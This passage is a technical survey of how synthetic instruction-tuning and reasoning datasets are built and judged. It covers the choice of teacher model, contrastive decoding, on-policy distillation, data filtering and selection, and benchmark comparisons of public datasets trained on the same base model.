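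*Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (Ichinose, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the same 7B teacher, Olmo-3. The earlier version had only supervised fine-tuning, while the later one also had preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, followed by reinforcement learning. Both answered the same 250,333 user requests. On WildBench, where a judge model rates answers to difficult requests from real users, Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.6 when trained on the earlier version's answers and 48.0 when trained on the later version's. A second student, Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 39.8 and 55.2, respectively.

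The two versions have the same size and architecture, so this comparison isolates the effect of the teacher's later training better than most. But preference training teaches a model to write responses that people or judges like, and a judge also scores the benchmark, so some of the gain may be in style. In a mild case of the paradox from the same paper, Qwen3-8B was a better teacher than Qwen3-30B-A3B on WildBench for two of three students, by 1.6 and 2.9 points, and the two were almost equal for the third.

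### What reconciles the findings

A teacher's ability matters most when it determines whether the dataset contains good solutions at all. In the Rust experiment, o4-mini failed most of the tasks. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, each teacher reached the correct answer in 78% to 86% of its traces. The figure was 85% for DeepSeek-R1 and 80% for Qwen-3-8B, so choosing the stronger teacher gave the student only slightly more correct solutions. A lack of ability probably also explains why Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct was a bad teacher even for its own base model.

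Among capable teachers, the way they write becomes more important. Ichinose and colleagues showed this by keeping the teacher model the same and changing how it chose its words. Their method, CoDIT, compares the finished chat model with its base model at every token. It considers only tokens to which the chat model gives a reasonably high probability, and picks the one whose probability has risen by the largest factor over the base model. If the chat model gives "The" a probability of 0.5 and "Here" 0.4, while the base model gives them 0.5 and 0.05, ordinary decoding favours "The", but CoDIT picks "Here" because it has become eight times as likely.

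CoDIT improved the WildBench score for all nine combinations of teacher and student. With Gemma-3-27B as the teacher, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 48.3 to 54.1. A judge model had rated CoDIT's responses about the same as ordinary ones, so their apparent quality cannot explain the gain. Ichinose and colleagues argue that CoDIT removes knowledge the chat model gained in pretraining, which a student cannot easily learn from responses, and keeps the behaviour it acquired later. Another possible explanation is that CoDIT chooses words that are less likely under a base model but still make sense in context, which is close to what Yang and colleagues look for in a trace with RSR. Nobody has tested whether CoDIT's responses have a lower RSR.

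How well a particular teacher suits a particular student also matters, though probably less. Qwen-2.5-3B scored 4.6 points higher when trained on Qwen-3-8B's traces than on DeepSeek-R1's, while the larger Qwen-3-14B scored 2.5 points higher with R1's. No general ranking of teachers can explain this reversal. Weak students do not always need weak teachers, however. Llama-3.1-8B was the weakest of the five students after training, and R1 was its second-best teacher, 0.1 points behind the best.

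For that student, the amount of data mattered more than the choice of teacher. It scored at most 28.2% when trained on 5,000 traces from a single teacher, but 41.5% when Yang and colleagues combined the traces of all 11 teachers into a set of 55,000. Qwen-3-14B did worse with the combined set (72.7%) than with 5,000 well-chosen traces (78.6%). A developer with several capable teachers can therefore learn more from a small trial with the intended student than from the teachers' benchmark scores.

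### On-policy distillation

All these methods search for a teacher whose text happens to suit the student. On-policy distillation avoids the search, because the student writes the text itself and the teacher only evaluates it. Each training step has three parts:

1. The student writes a response to an instruction.
2. The teacher reads the response and, at every position, calculates its own probabilities for the next token.
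3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at those positions.

With $p_\theta$ for the student's probabilities and $q$ for the teacher's, a common form of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_t \sum_k p_\theta(k \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{p_\theta(k \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(k \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

The important difference from SFT is that the expectation is over responses $y$ that the student generates. The text is therefore familiar to the student, and the new information comes from the teacher's probabilities.

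In the problem about the baker's rolls, a student might write "17 × 6 = 112" and then "112 + 5 = 117". If the student gave "112" a probability of 0.10 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 4.6, a large penalty. But "117" gets almost no penalty, because the teacher would also write "117" after "112 + 5 =". The penalty therefore falls on the step that went wrong, while a reward for the final answer would only show that the response had failed. The teacher may also give a high probability to "Wait" right after the mistake, so the student learns to recover from its own errors. A dataset of the teacher's traces would show such a recovery only if the teacher had made a similar mistake.

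On-policy distillation is also more lenient on a small student, because it mainly penalises writing things that the teacher would not write and does not require the student to reproduce everything that the teacher might. In the earlier example, the teacher begins its answer about the French capital with "It" 50% of the time, "The" 30% of the time and "Paris" 20% of the time. A student that always begins with "It" has an on-policy loss of only 0.69 at that position. Under classical distillation, its loss would be infinite, because it gives no probability to "The" or "Paris".

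On-policy distillation should help most when the student can already produce reasonable attempts and the teacher's own text is a poor fit for the student. If the student's attempts go wrong from the start, the teacher has to predict the continuation of a hopeless response, and its probabilities may be of little use. A student that never reaches the second half of a proof also gets no feedback on how to write it. Starting with SFT on the teacher's traces can solve this problem.

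Huang and colleagues tested a weaker version of the same idea in 2026. Their student still trained on text written by the teachers, but before each pass through the data they measured the student again and selected examples that suited its current state. For Qwen2.5-3B, this produced modest gains, raising accuracy on GSM8K from 75.6% with a fixed selection to 79.2% and scores on four other tasks by 0.5 to 2.6 points. Some of the improvement may come from seeing more varied examples, and the repeated measurements made training take about 53% longer.

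On-policy distillation also has practical drawbacks. The student has to generate new text throughout training, and the teacher has to process all of it. The usual version can't use closed teachers. And because the training text comes from one student at one stage of training, it is of little use to any other model. A fixed set of a teacher's responses takes more work to match to each student, but its makers can publish it, and other developers can filter it, combine it with other data and reuse it.

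## Filtering, difficulty, variety and size

A teacher model can write far more examples than a student needs, and some of them will be bad. Experiments only partly support the obvious policy of throwing out wrong answers and keeping hard, varied questions. The choice of questions has a large effect, but checking the answers often has little or none, and studies disagree about whether harder questions are better.

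### AlpaGasus

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each of Alpaca's 52,002 responses from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5 (about 18%) and fine-tuned LLaMA on them with Alpaca's settings. Training the 7B model took 14 minutes instead of 80.

The smaller dataset produced the better chatbot. GPT-4 judged the new model better than Alpaca on all four sets of test instructions. Three people also compared the 13B versions on 160 instructions, and the new model won 63 times, lost 33 and tied 64. On benchmarks with known answers, its advantage was much smaller. The table gives results for the 7B models.

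| Training data | BBH | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 random examples | 31.9 | 11.6 | 36.9 |
| 9,229 filtered examples | 33.8 | 12.2 | 38.8 |
| All 52,002 examples | 33.0 | 11.7 | 40.9 |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so the first two scores in that column differ by one problem. On MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, the full dataset was still the best.

The size of the dataset still mattered after filtering. Students trained on 3,000 or 6,000 of the filtered examples did worse than one trained on all 9,229. Lowering the threshold from 4.5 to 4 left 39,000 examples, and a student trained on those was only about as good as Alpaca.

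### Random subsets as a baseline

A filter is worth using only if it beats a random subset of the same size. AlpaGasus did so on Alpaca, whose responses contained many errors, but the result does not hold generally. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B in more than 60 configurations, using four source datasets and several selection methods, including ChatGPT's ratings. On AlpacaEval, only DEITA, which combines quality scores with a rule against choosing similar examples, consistently beat random subsets.

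The results also varied with the size of the subset and the benchmark. Of the methods tested, Cherry was the best at choosing 5,000 examples from Dolly, a human-written dataset, but the worst at choosing 10,000. Random subsets did worst on MMLU but were competitive on an average of seven tasks. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise the response that follows an instruction, the full dataset beat every subset.

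Filtering doesn't always save money. Diddee and Ippolito estimate that rating Alpaca's examples with ChatGPT cost $12.66 and that fine-tuning on all of them cost $15.60. Cherry, which has to train a model before it can score examples, cost $111.

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with larger and more varied pools, including WildChat. It used each method to select 10,000 examples, then compared the students trained on them with five students trained on random draws. No method was significantly better than random selection, although a comparison with five draws could easily miss a small advantage.

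### Selecting from millions of examples

Some methods get worse when they have more examples to choose from. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, selected 10,000 examples for each of seven benchmarks, first from a pool of 200,000 and then from 5.8 million. One method took the responses with the highest surprisal for the student's base model, Llama 2 7B. Another used Cherry's measure, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which is commonly written as

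$$\mathrm{IFD}(y \mid x) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)}$$

where PPL, or perplexity, is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. If a response $y$ has a perplexity of 20 on its own and 8 after its instruction $x$, its IFD is 0.4. A high value means that the instruction did little to help the model predict the response. The table shows the average score over the seven benchmarks.

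| Selection method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with equal shares from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest surprisal | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Highest IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Most similar to the target task | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Choosing 10,000 examples from 5.8 million keeps only the top 0.17%. Examples with surprisal that high are probably more often garbled or mismatched than usefully difficult.

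The similarity method, RDS+, compares the student's internal representation of each candidate with its representations of sample questions from the target task. It also worked when Ivison and colleagues selected a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks, and that set beat Tülu 2's human-curated mixture. But RDS+ requires sample questions that resemble the test. It finds examples relevant to that test, which is easier than finding examples that are good for any purpose.

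### How OpenThoughts tested each step

Most of these studies selected examples from finished datasets. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a dataset and used the results to create OpenThoughts 3. In each main experiment, they changed one step of the process, produced 31,600 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. They then adopted one of the best options and moved on to the next step. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the responses until the final step, when they compared teacher models.

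Unless noted otherwise, the OpenThoughts scores below are averages over eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. The student model averaged about 31 before the OpenThoughts training. Differences of a point mean little, since the model trained on the best source of programming questions scored 38.8 in one round of experiments and 39.9 in the next.

### Question sources and mixtures

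The source of the questions had one of the largest effects. Guha and colleagues tested 27 sources for programming, 21 for mathematics and 14 for science. R1 answered all the questions, so the differences must come from the questions and the kind of reasoning they prompted. The best programming source (38.8) was code golf, in which people try to write the shortest possible program. The worst (21.6) was a collection of requests for database queries, which left the student about 10 points below its score before training. Questions written by people did no better overall than questions written by models.

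Combining many sources lowered the score. With the number of examples fixed, the score was 39.9 with the best programming source alone, 41.3 with the best two, 38.6 with the best four, 37.0 with the best eight and 36.4 with the best sixteen. Two sources were also enough for science, and one was best for mathematics.

Guha and colleagues conclude that the quality of the sources matters more than their diversity. Every source added was worse than those already included, so the experiment does not show that variety itself is harmful. The sixteen programming sources averaged 35.3 when used individually, and the mixture scored 36.4. For mathematics, the sixteen sources averaged 34.6 and the mixture scored 33.8. In both subjects, the mixture scored about the same as the average of its sources, so variety made little difference.

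### Difficult questions and long responses

The researchers then chose questions within the best sources. In one method, GPT-4o-mini rated each question's difficulty, and the researchers kept the hardest. In another, a model answered each question without R1's long reasoning, and they kept the questions with the longest answers. In each cell of the table, the first score is the average over all eight benchmarks, and the second covers only those in the questions' subject.

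| Questions kept | Programming | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.7 / 28.6 | 35.2 / 56.6 | 33.8 / 44.6 |
| Rated most difficult | 43.0 / 27.7 | 35.5 / 59.3 | 33.5 / 46.4 |
| Longest answers from GPT-4.1-mini | 40.5 / 26.8 | 41.9 / 66.0 | 35.9 / 50.9 |

Guha and colleagues adopted the difficulty filter for programming because of its overall score, but the gain came entirely from the mathematics and science benchmarks, and the student's programming did not improve. Another of their experiments suggests that such gains may disappear once science data is added. Students trained on two different programming datasets scored 47.3 and 36.7 on GPQA Diamond, but both scored 52.7 after the researchers added the same science data to each dataset.

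Selecting by length worked much better for mathematics and science. A question that needs a long answer probably also makes R1 reason for longer, so the student may have trained on more tokens even though the number of examples was the same. Long traces do seem valuable. When the researchers removed all traces longer than 8,192 tokens from a set of 12,000 examples, the average score on four benchmarks fell from 51.4 to 42.3, though the smaller number of examples may explain part of the drop.

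### Several answers to each question

Good questions are limited in number, but a teacher can answer each one many times. With 16 answers per question, 31,600 examples require 1,975 questions. The student scored higher with 16 answers per question than with one in science (36.2 versus 35.0) and programming (41.3 versus 39.8), but lower in mathematics (40.1 versus 41.7). Because these differences are small, the researchers used 16 answers in all three subjects, which let them build a much larger dataset from the same questions.

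In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) built two datasets. They generated 128 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems for one, and 4 solutions to each of 16,000 problems for the other, then kept the correct solutions. Four base models each did about equally well when trained on either dataset.

Both results concern narrow sets of tasks, and an assistant that handles all kinds of requests needs more varied data. In the 5.8-million-example pool of Ivison and colleagues, most of the data came from two sources, FLAN and Open Orca. Drawing equally from every source instead of in proportion to its size raised the AlpacaEval score from 15.1 to 29.0.

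### Checking the answers

Checking answers is common in building reasoning datasets, as DeepSeek did for the R1-Distill models. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, filtered them in various ways, and trained on 31,600 of those that remained. They also trained on all 63,200.

| Answers kept | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Judged correct by GPT-4o-mini | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |
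| In agreement with most other answers | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| All 63,200 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |

In mathematics, no filter beat random selection. Some filters helped in programming and science, but none was clearly better than keeping everything, so OpenThoughts 3 has no answer filter.

GPT-4o-mini is weaker at mathematics than the model it was checking, which could explain part of this. But other checks failed too. Students trained on programs that had passed automatically written tests scored 36.0 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 38.5 for students trained on unchecked programs. In another experiment, a rule-based check of mathematical answers kept 83,000 examples, while a model's check kept 114,000. The student scored 22.7% on AIME 2025 with the smaller set and 44.0% with the larger one.

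### Why removing wrong answers may not help

A trace with a wrong answer may still consist mostly of sound reasoning. Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B solve 3,000 problems 16 times each, which gave 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 wrong ones. Student models trained only on the wrong traces were 97.7% as accurate in mathematics as those trained on the correct ones.

Students trained only on wrong solutions improved even on the problems they had trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 21.5 points on those problems, compared with 23.3 points after training on correct solutions. If it had mainly memorised answers, its accuracy should have fallen. Like Li and colleagues, Yu and colleagues conclude that students mostly learn how to organise a long solution. They also found that wrong traces are useful when correct ones are scarce. With 512 correct traces, a small student averaged 20.4%, and adding five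 times as many wrong ones raised this to 26.4%.

Filtering out wrong answers also removes more of the hard questions, which require the most reasoning. R1 correctly answered more than 75% of the mathematics questions that GPT-4o-mini had rated easiest and less than 57% of those it had rated hardest. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 of each. If a perfect check for correct answers keeps 750 easy examples and 570 hard ones, the share of hard questions falls from 50% to 43%.

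### When checking should help

Checking should help more when the student can already write a solution. Guha and colleagues compared the first OpenThoughts dataset, which included a check, with an unchecked version. A 32B student scored 64.5 with checked answers and 62.1 without the check, while a 7B student scored 41.9 with checked answers and 45.0 without. GPT-4o's decline after training on wrong answers fits this pattern. Checking is also worthwhile when a teacher keeps making the same kind of error.

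A trace that reaches the correct answer may still not be worth keeping. Some developers show the teacher the answer and ask it to write the reasoning, so every trace ends correctly and passes a check of its final answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a student trained on such traces scored 16.2 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on traces written without seeing the answer. Most of the loss came from traces that stated the answer early and then justified it. Telling the teacher to derive the answer first recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

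Such checks also miss faulty steps. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compared a medical model before and after training on a teacher's traces. On questions that both versions answered correctly, the share of judgeable steps that were wrong rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

### The final OpenThoughts dataset

In the last step, QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 in all three subjects, although R1 is the stronger model on several of the benchmarks. The average scores for programming questions were 44.2 with QwQ-32B and 42.3 with R1, and for mathematics they were 44.2 and 41.6.

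Guha and colleagues then scaled up the process to 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. The student trained on them is OpenThinker3-7B. The table compares it with the same student trained at two earlier dataset sizes and with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples.

| Benchmark | No examples | 100,000 | 1.2 million | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
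|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 | 51.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 41.0 | 53.3 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | 70.8 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 51.0 | 53.7 | 33.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (May 2023 to May 2024) | 36.2 | 43.7 | 64.5 | 48.7 |

OpenThinker3-7B averaged 55.3 over twelve benchmarks, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 42.9. The 20-point gap on GPQA Diamond is probably overstated, because R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got higher scores elsewhere: DeepSeek reported 49.1, and a separate test by Guha and colleagues gave 48.8. The lead in mathematics is more convincing because the researchers did not use AIME 2025 to make any of their choices.

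More data kept helping on the harder mathematics and programming tests, but MATH-500 scores were close to their limit by 100,000 examples. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, the final score (10.2) was below the student's score before training (12.7). More data therefore helps most where the student can still improve by reasoning. Self-Instruct's short responses left less room for such improvement, which may be why its gains levelled off so early.

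### Selecting by the student's current state

OpenThoughts chose its questions before training began. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, let the student's progress guide the choice. Each round has four steps:

1. The student answers a set of seed questions.
2. The software selects the 1,000 questions for which the student's own answer has the highest average surprisal, a sign that it was unsure.
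3. The teacher, usually GPT-4o, writes a new question modelled on each of these and then solves it.
4. A fresh copy of the student trains on all the examples generated so far and becomes the student for the next round.

The tests used four mathematics and logic tasks, each with a different student model. Choosing seeds at random required 33% to 100% more data to match the best selection method. Surprisal was the most reliable criterion overall and took much less compute than having a large model judge each answer. On Game of 24, a number puzzle, selection with a reward model did worse than random choice.

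New questions were often much easier or harder than their seeds, but difficult seeds produced more difficult questions on average. Methods that also selected for variety did little better than random selection.

### Selecting examples that help with related ones

Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, measured usefulness more directly. They placed a candidate example in the prompt before a related question and checked whether the model could then predict the correct response more easily. For a candidate $a$ and a related example with instruction $x_b$ and response $y_b$, the influence is

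$$\mathrm{ICI}_{a \to b} = \mathrm{IFD}(y_b \mid x_b) - \mathrm{IFD}(y_b \mid a, x_b)$$

If the related example has an IFD of 0.4, and adding the candidate lowers it to 0.3, the influence is 0.1. The final score averages the influence over several related examples, with more weight on the less similar ones. Another rule avoids selecting near-duplicates.

They used the method to choose 10% of Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on it. A judge compared this student with one trained on the full dataset, on a scale where 1 means parity. The student scored 1.215, or 1.155 when the data was selected without the rule against near-duplicates, so variety helped here. But a student trained on data selected by IFD alone scored 1.198, and on the WizardLM dataset IFD alone did slightly better than the new method. The main comparisons lack a random tenth,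 so they do not show how much of the gain came from using less data. In a separate medical test, the method beat random selection on most measures.

Han and Huang report positive rank correlations between IFD, a measure of difficulty, and unweighted influence, at 0.39 for Alpaca-GPT4 and 0.26 for WizardLM, although they describe the relationship as negative. Still, the hardest examples were not especially helpful. The hardest 10% and the most influential 10% shared 10.1% of their examples in Alpaca-GPT4 and 14.4% in WizardLM, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

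### Why the results on difficulty conflict

The studies use the same word for different properties, and they compare against different baselines.

| What counted as difficult | Result of selecting it |
|---|---|
| A response with high surprisal for the base model (Ivison and colleagues) | Much worse than random |
| High IFD (Ivison and colleagues) | Worse than random on average |
| High IFD (Han and Huang) | Better than the full dataset |
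| A question that GPT-4o-mini rated as hard (Guha and colleagues) | Better overall for programming questions, little change for the others |
| A question on which the student was unsure of its own answer (Kessler and colleagues) | Usually better than random |

Both strange and informative responses have high surprisal, so selecting for it in a raw pool of millions collects many bad responses. Kessler and colleagues largely avoided this problem by starting from clean question sets, measuring the student's uncertainty about its own answer, and having the teacher write a new question and solution. Bad responses therefore never entered the training data directly.

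Which selection method does better can also depend on the benchmark. When Ivison and colleagues selected data from the smaller pool, selecting by IFD gave a score of 45.9 on AlpacaEval, a judge-based test, compared with 33.2 for balanced random selection. On SQuAD, a test of finding short answers in a passage, IFD gave the lower score, 57.9 compared with 80.6.

Difficult problems may not be necessary to teach a way of reasoning. Yu and colleagues selected problems that a base model had solved in at least seven of eight attempts, which left 444 problems for an 8B student and 643 for a 14B one. Training on many solutions to these easy problems improved the students about as much as training on solutions to 3,000 random problems. Harder questions should matter more when a student lacks the necessary methods, or when they lead the teacher to write longer traces. Separating these two effects would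 require comparing easy and hard questions with the same number of training tokens, but the OpenThoughts experiments fixed only the number of examples.

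## One base model, many datasets: what each benchmark shows

Experiments that change one step in making a dataset show what that step contributes, but developers often have to choose between finished datasets that differ in many ways. The scores published by the datasets' makers are hard to compare because they come from different base models, training settings and tests. Several groups have therefore fine-tuned separate copies of the same base model, each on a different public dataset.

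### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Researchers can attribute a difference in scores to the data only if they keep the base model, the training settings and the tests the same. Small differences in how they run a test can change scores as much as a different dataset would, as the conflicting GPQA Diamond scores for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B showed.

*OpenDataArena* (2025) compared more than 120 datasets this way, using 22 benchmarks and over 600 training runs, but it did not use the same settings for every dataset. For the base model Qwen2.5-7B, it cut examples off at 4,096 tokens, or at 32,768 if the dataset contained long reasoning traces, because many traces would have exceeded the lower limit. It also used a learning rate ten times higher for the long traces. A difference in scores between a dataset of short answers and a dataset of long traces may therefore partly reflect the learning rate.

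Dataset size also complicates the comparison, because with the same number of passes over each dataset, a student trained on a larger one gets more training. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by drawing 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets. But a developer who plans to use a whole dataset would want the comparison to include the effect of its size.

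### Twelve datasets on LLaMA 13B

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, an early comparison from 2023, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on each of 12 datasets and on two mixtures. The table shows some of the results. TydiQA contains questions in 11 languages, each with a passage that includes the answer. For HumanEval, a problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts works. The AlpacaEval scores come from the benchmark's first version, with GPT-4 as the judge.

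| Training data | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | not tested |
| FLAN V2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Chain-of-thought | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Self-Instruct | 30.4 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
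| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Mixture of seven datasets | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

The ranking of the datasets depends on the test. Of all the datasets and mixtures, FLAN V2 led to the highest score on MMLU and the lowest on AlpacaEval. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 questions. A gap of two points there would be only four questions.

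The chain-of-thought set, which consists of academic questions with step-by-step answers written by people, is the most clearly specialized. It raised the GSM8K score from 14.5 to 40.0, but it includes GSM8K's own training questions (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Camels in a Changing Climate*). The model had therefore trained on the same kind of problems as the test, which makes the gain weaker evidence of better reasoning in general. On BBH, which covers a wider range of reasoning tasks, the score rose by only 2.6 points.

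Specialised data did not always produce the best score in its own subject. Code-Alpaca, a set of 20,000 programming examples, raised the HumanEval score to 34.2, but GPT4-Alpaca, a general dataset, raised it to 36.6. Code-Alpaca's responses came from text-davinci-003, so GPT4-Alpaca's better teacher model may have made up for its smaller number of programming examples.

### Alpaca with a different response writer

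Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca both have 52,002 examples and nearly the same instructions, but text-davinci-003 wrote the responses in Alpaca and GPT-4 wrote those in GPT4-Alpaca. Comparing them nearly isolates the effect of the responses, although GPT-4's are also two and a half times as long, averaging 162 tokens.

The new responses nearly tripled the AlpacaEval win rate, from 21.9% to 63.1%, but MMLU rose by only 1.9 points. A student model that had learned much more from GPT-4 should have improved more on a test of knowledge. GPT-4 was also the judge, so it may have preferred answers that resembled its own, and judges tend to favour longer answers. GSM8K rose from Alpaca's 9.5 to 16.5, only two points above the untuned model.

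On TydiQA, the score fell from 31.1 to 23.5, far below the untuned model's 43.2. Wang and colleagues suggest that students forget some of their other languages when the training data contains little but English. The scoring method may also be responsible, because it measures how many words an answer shares with a short reference. If the reference is "1889" and the student writes "It was completed in 1889", the answer contains the whole reference, but only one of its five words matches, so it scores 33 out of 100. ShareGPT and Open Assistant, which also have long responses, lowered the score to 30.5 and 33.4. ChatGPT did much better than the untuned 30B LLaMA on the other tests, but scored lower on this one (51.9 against 55.3).

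Changing the model that wrote the responses also had a large effect on a test that prompts models to produce hateful text. The Alpaca student produced hateful text 58.1% of the time and the GPT4-Alpaca student 1.2%. GPT-4 itself produced it 10.6% of the time, and Wang and colleagues suspect that their students had learned to refuse too readily.

### Datasets that made the model worse

Training on Self-Instruct lowered the student's score on every benchmark in the table that has an answer key. Its MMLU score dropped from 42.3 to 30.4, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Wang and colleagues blame the quality of the responses, since GPT-3 wrote them before it had any instruction training.

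Much of GPT-3's 33-point gain from training on the same dataset may have come from learning when to stop, which could explain why this result seems to contradict it. In the later comparison, the GSM8K prompt contained eight worked examples and the BBH prompt three, so the untuned LLaMA model already had examples of the answer format. It had little to gain from learning that format in training and could still learn flaws from the dataset.

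Good data can do similar damage if its answers have the wrong form. SuperNI, the training set from Super-NaturalInstructions, lowered LLaMA's BBH score from 39.3 to 4.5 and its GSM8K score from 14.5 to 4.0, but raised its MMLU score to 49.7. People wrote SuperNI's instructions, but its responses averaged only 39 tokens. LLaMA probably learned to answer immediately, which works for multiple-choice questions but not for problems that need several steps.

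A judge model and human raters can also disagree about which student is better. Wang and colleagues compared a 7B student trained on the seven-dataset mixture with a 65B student trained only on human-written data. The 7B student had the higher win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge (48.6% against 43.4%), but people who judged each answer on its own found more of the 65B student's answers acceptable. The 65B student also scored higher on GSM8K (60.0 against 25.0).

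### Magpie on Llama-3-8B

Xu and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *Magpie* with a stronger base model, Llama-3-8B. The AlpacaEval 2 column gives length-controlled win rates. OpenHermes 2.5 combines a million examples from many public datasets.

| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | 8.5 | 5.1 | 65.6 | 42.9 |
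| ShareGPT | 112,000 | 9.7 | 6.5 | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| WildChat | 652,000 | 14.6 | 8.7 | 66.0 | 48.8 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 1 million | 12.9 | 8.2 | 65.7 | 67.0 |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | 300,000 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 64.3 | 47.9 |
| Magpie-Pro with added reasoning data | 450,000 | not reported | not reported | 65.7 | 63.1 |

The model trained on Magpie-Pro has almost twice the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of the one trained on OpenHermes 2.5, but it scores 19 points lower on GSM8K. MMLU scores hardly differ between the datasets. A developer who looked only at the judge-based tests would choose Magpie-Pro, but OpenHermes would be the better choice for a model that needs to do arithmetic.

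The instructions account for part of Magpie's success. Xu and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct generate 100,000 examples each with Self-Instruct and Magpie. The student trained on the Self-Instruct data had a length-controlled win rate of 7.2%, and the one trained on the Magpie data had 20.2%. The teacher was the same, so the difference must come from the questions and the kind of answers they led to.

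The model that wrote the responses also mattered, more than the paper suggests. When Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered the same Magpie instructions instead of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the student's win rate fell by a third, from 22.7% to 15.0%, barely above that of the student trained on WildChat. Xu and colleagues call this a slight degradation and conclude that Magpie's success depends little on the response generator.

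Magpie-Pro was weak in mathematics because few of its questions required reasoning. Xu and colleagues used system prompts to generate 150,000 more examples in mathematics, programming and reasoning, and added them to the original 300,000. The GSM8K score rose from 47.9 to 63.1, which closed most of the gap to OpenHermes 2.5. MMLU rose by 1.4 points, while TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.7. The new student averaged 64.2 over seven benchmarks. The paper gives OpenHermes 2.5 an average of 66.2, but the seven scores it lists average 64.4, so the two may be almost equal.

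This is good evidence that the missing content caused the low score. The paper reports no AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard result for the combined dataset, so it is unknown whether the addition made the model worse at conversation.

### Mixtures

The usual way to handle these trade-offs is to combine datasets. In Wang and colleagues' table, the mixture of seven datasets had the highest average, 45.2 compared with 42.0 for ShareGPT, although it came first on only two of the six tests. It kept the GSM8K gain from the chain-of-thought set and most of GPT4-Alpaca's programming gain. On AlpacaEval, however, it scored 14 points lower than ShareGPT alone, perhaps because the academic datasets had trained the student model to give short answers.

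The proportions of the mixture also affect scores. For the Tülu 2 models, Ivison and colleagues halved the number of chain-of-thought examples in this mixture to 50,000 and added data such as WizardLM's and an open reproduction of Orca's. With LLaMA-2 13B as the base model, the AlpacaEval score rose from 67.7 to 78.9 and HumanEval from 38.9 to 49.0, while GSM8K fell from 53.0 to 46.0.

Ivison and colleagues also report that the new mixture raised the average score by 13% for the 7B model but only 1% for the 70B model, and suggest that data quality may matter less as models grow. Much of that contrast comes from the toxicity test, one of eight in the average. The 7B model's rate of toxic answers fell from 39.9% to 7.0%, while the 70B model's was already zero with the old mixture. Over the other seven tests, the gains were 2.5 points at 7B, 3.0 at 13B and 1.1 at 70B, so the largest model still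 gained least, but the gains did not decline steadily with size.

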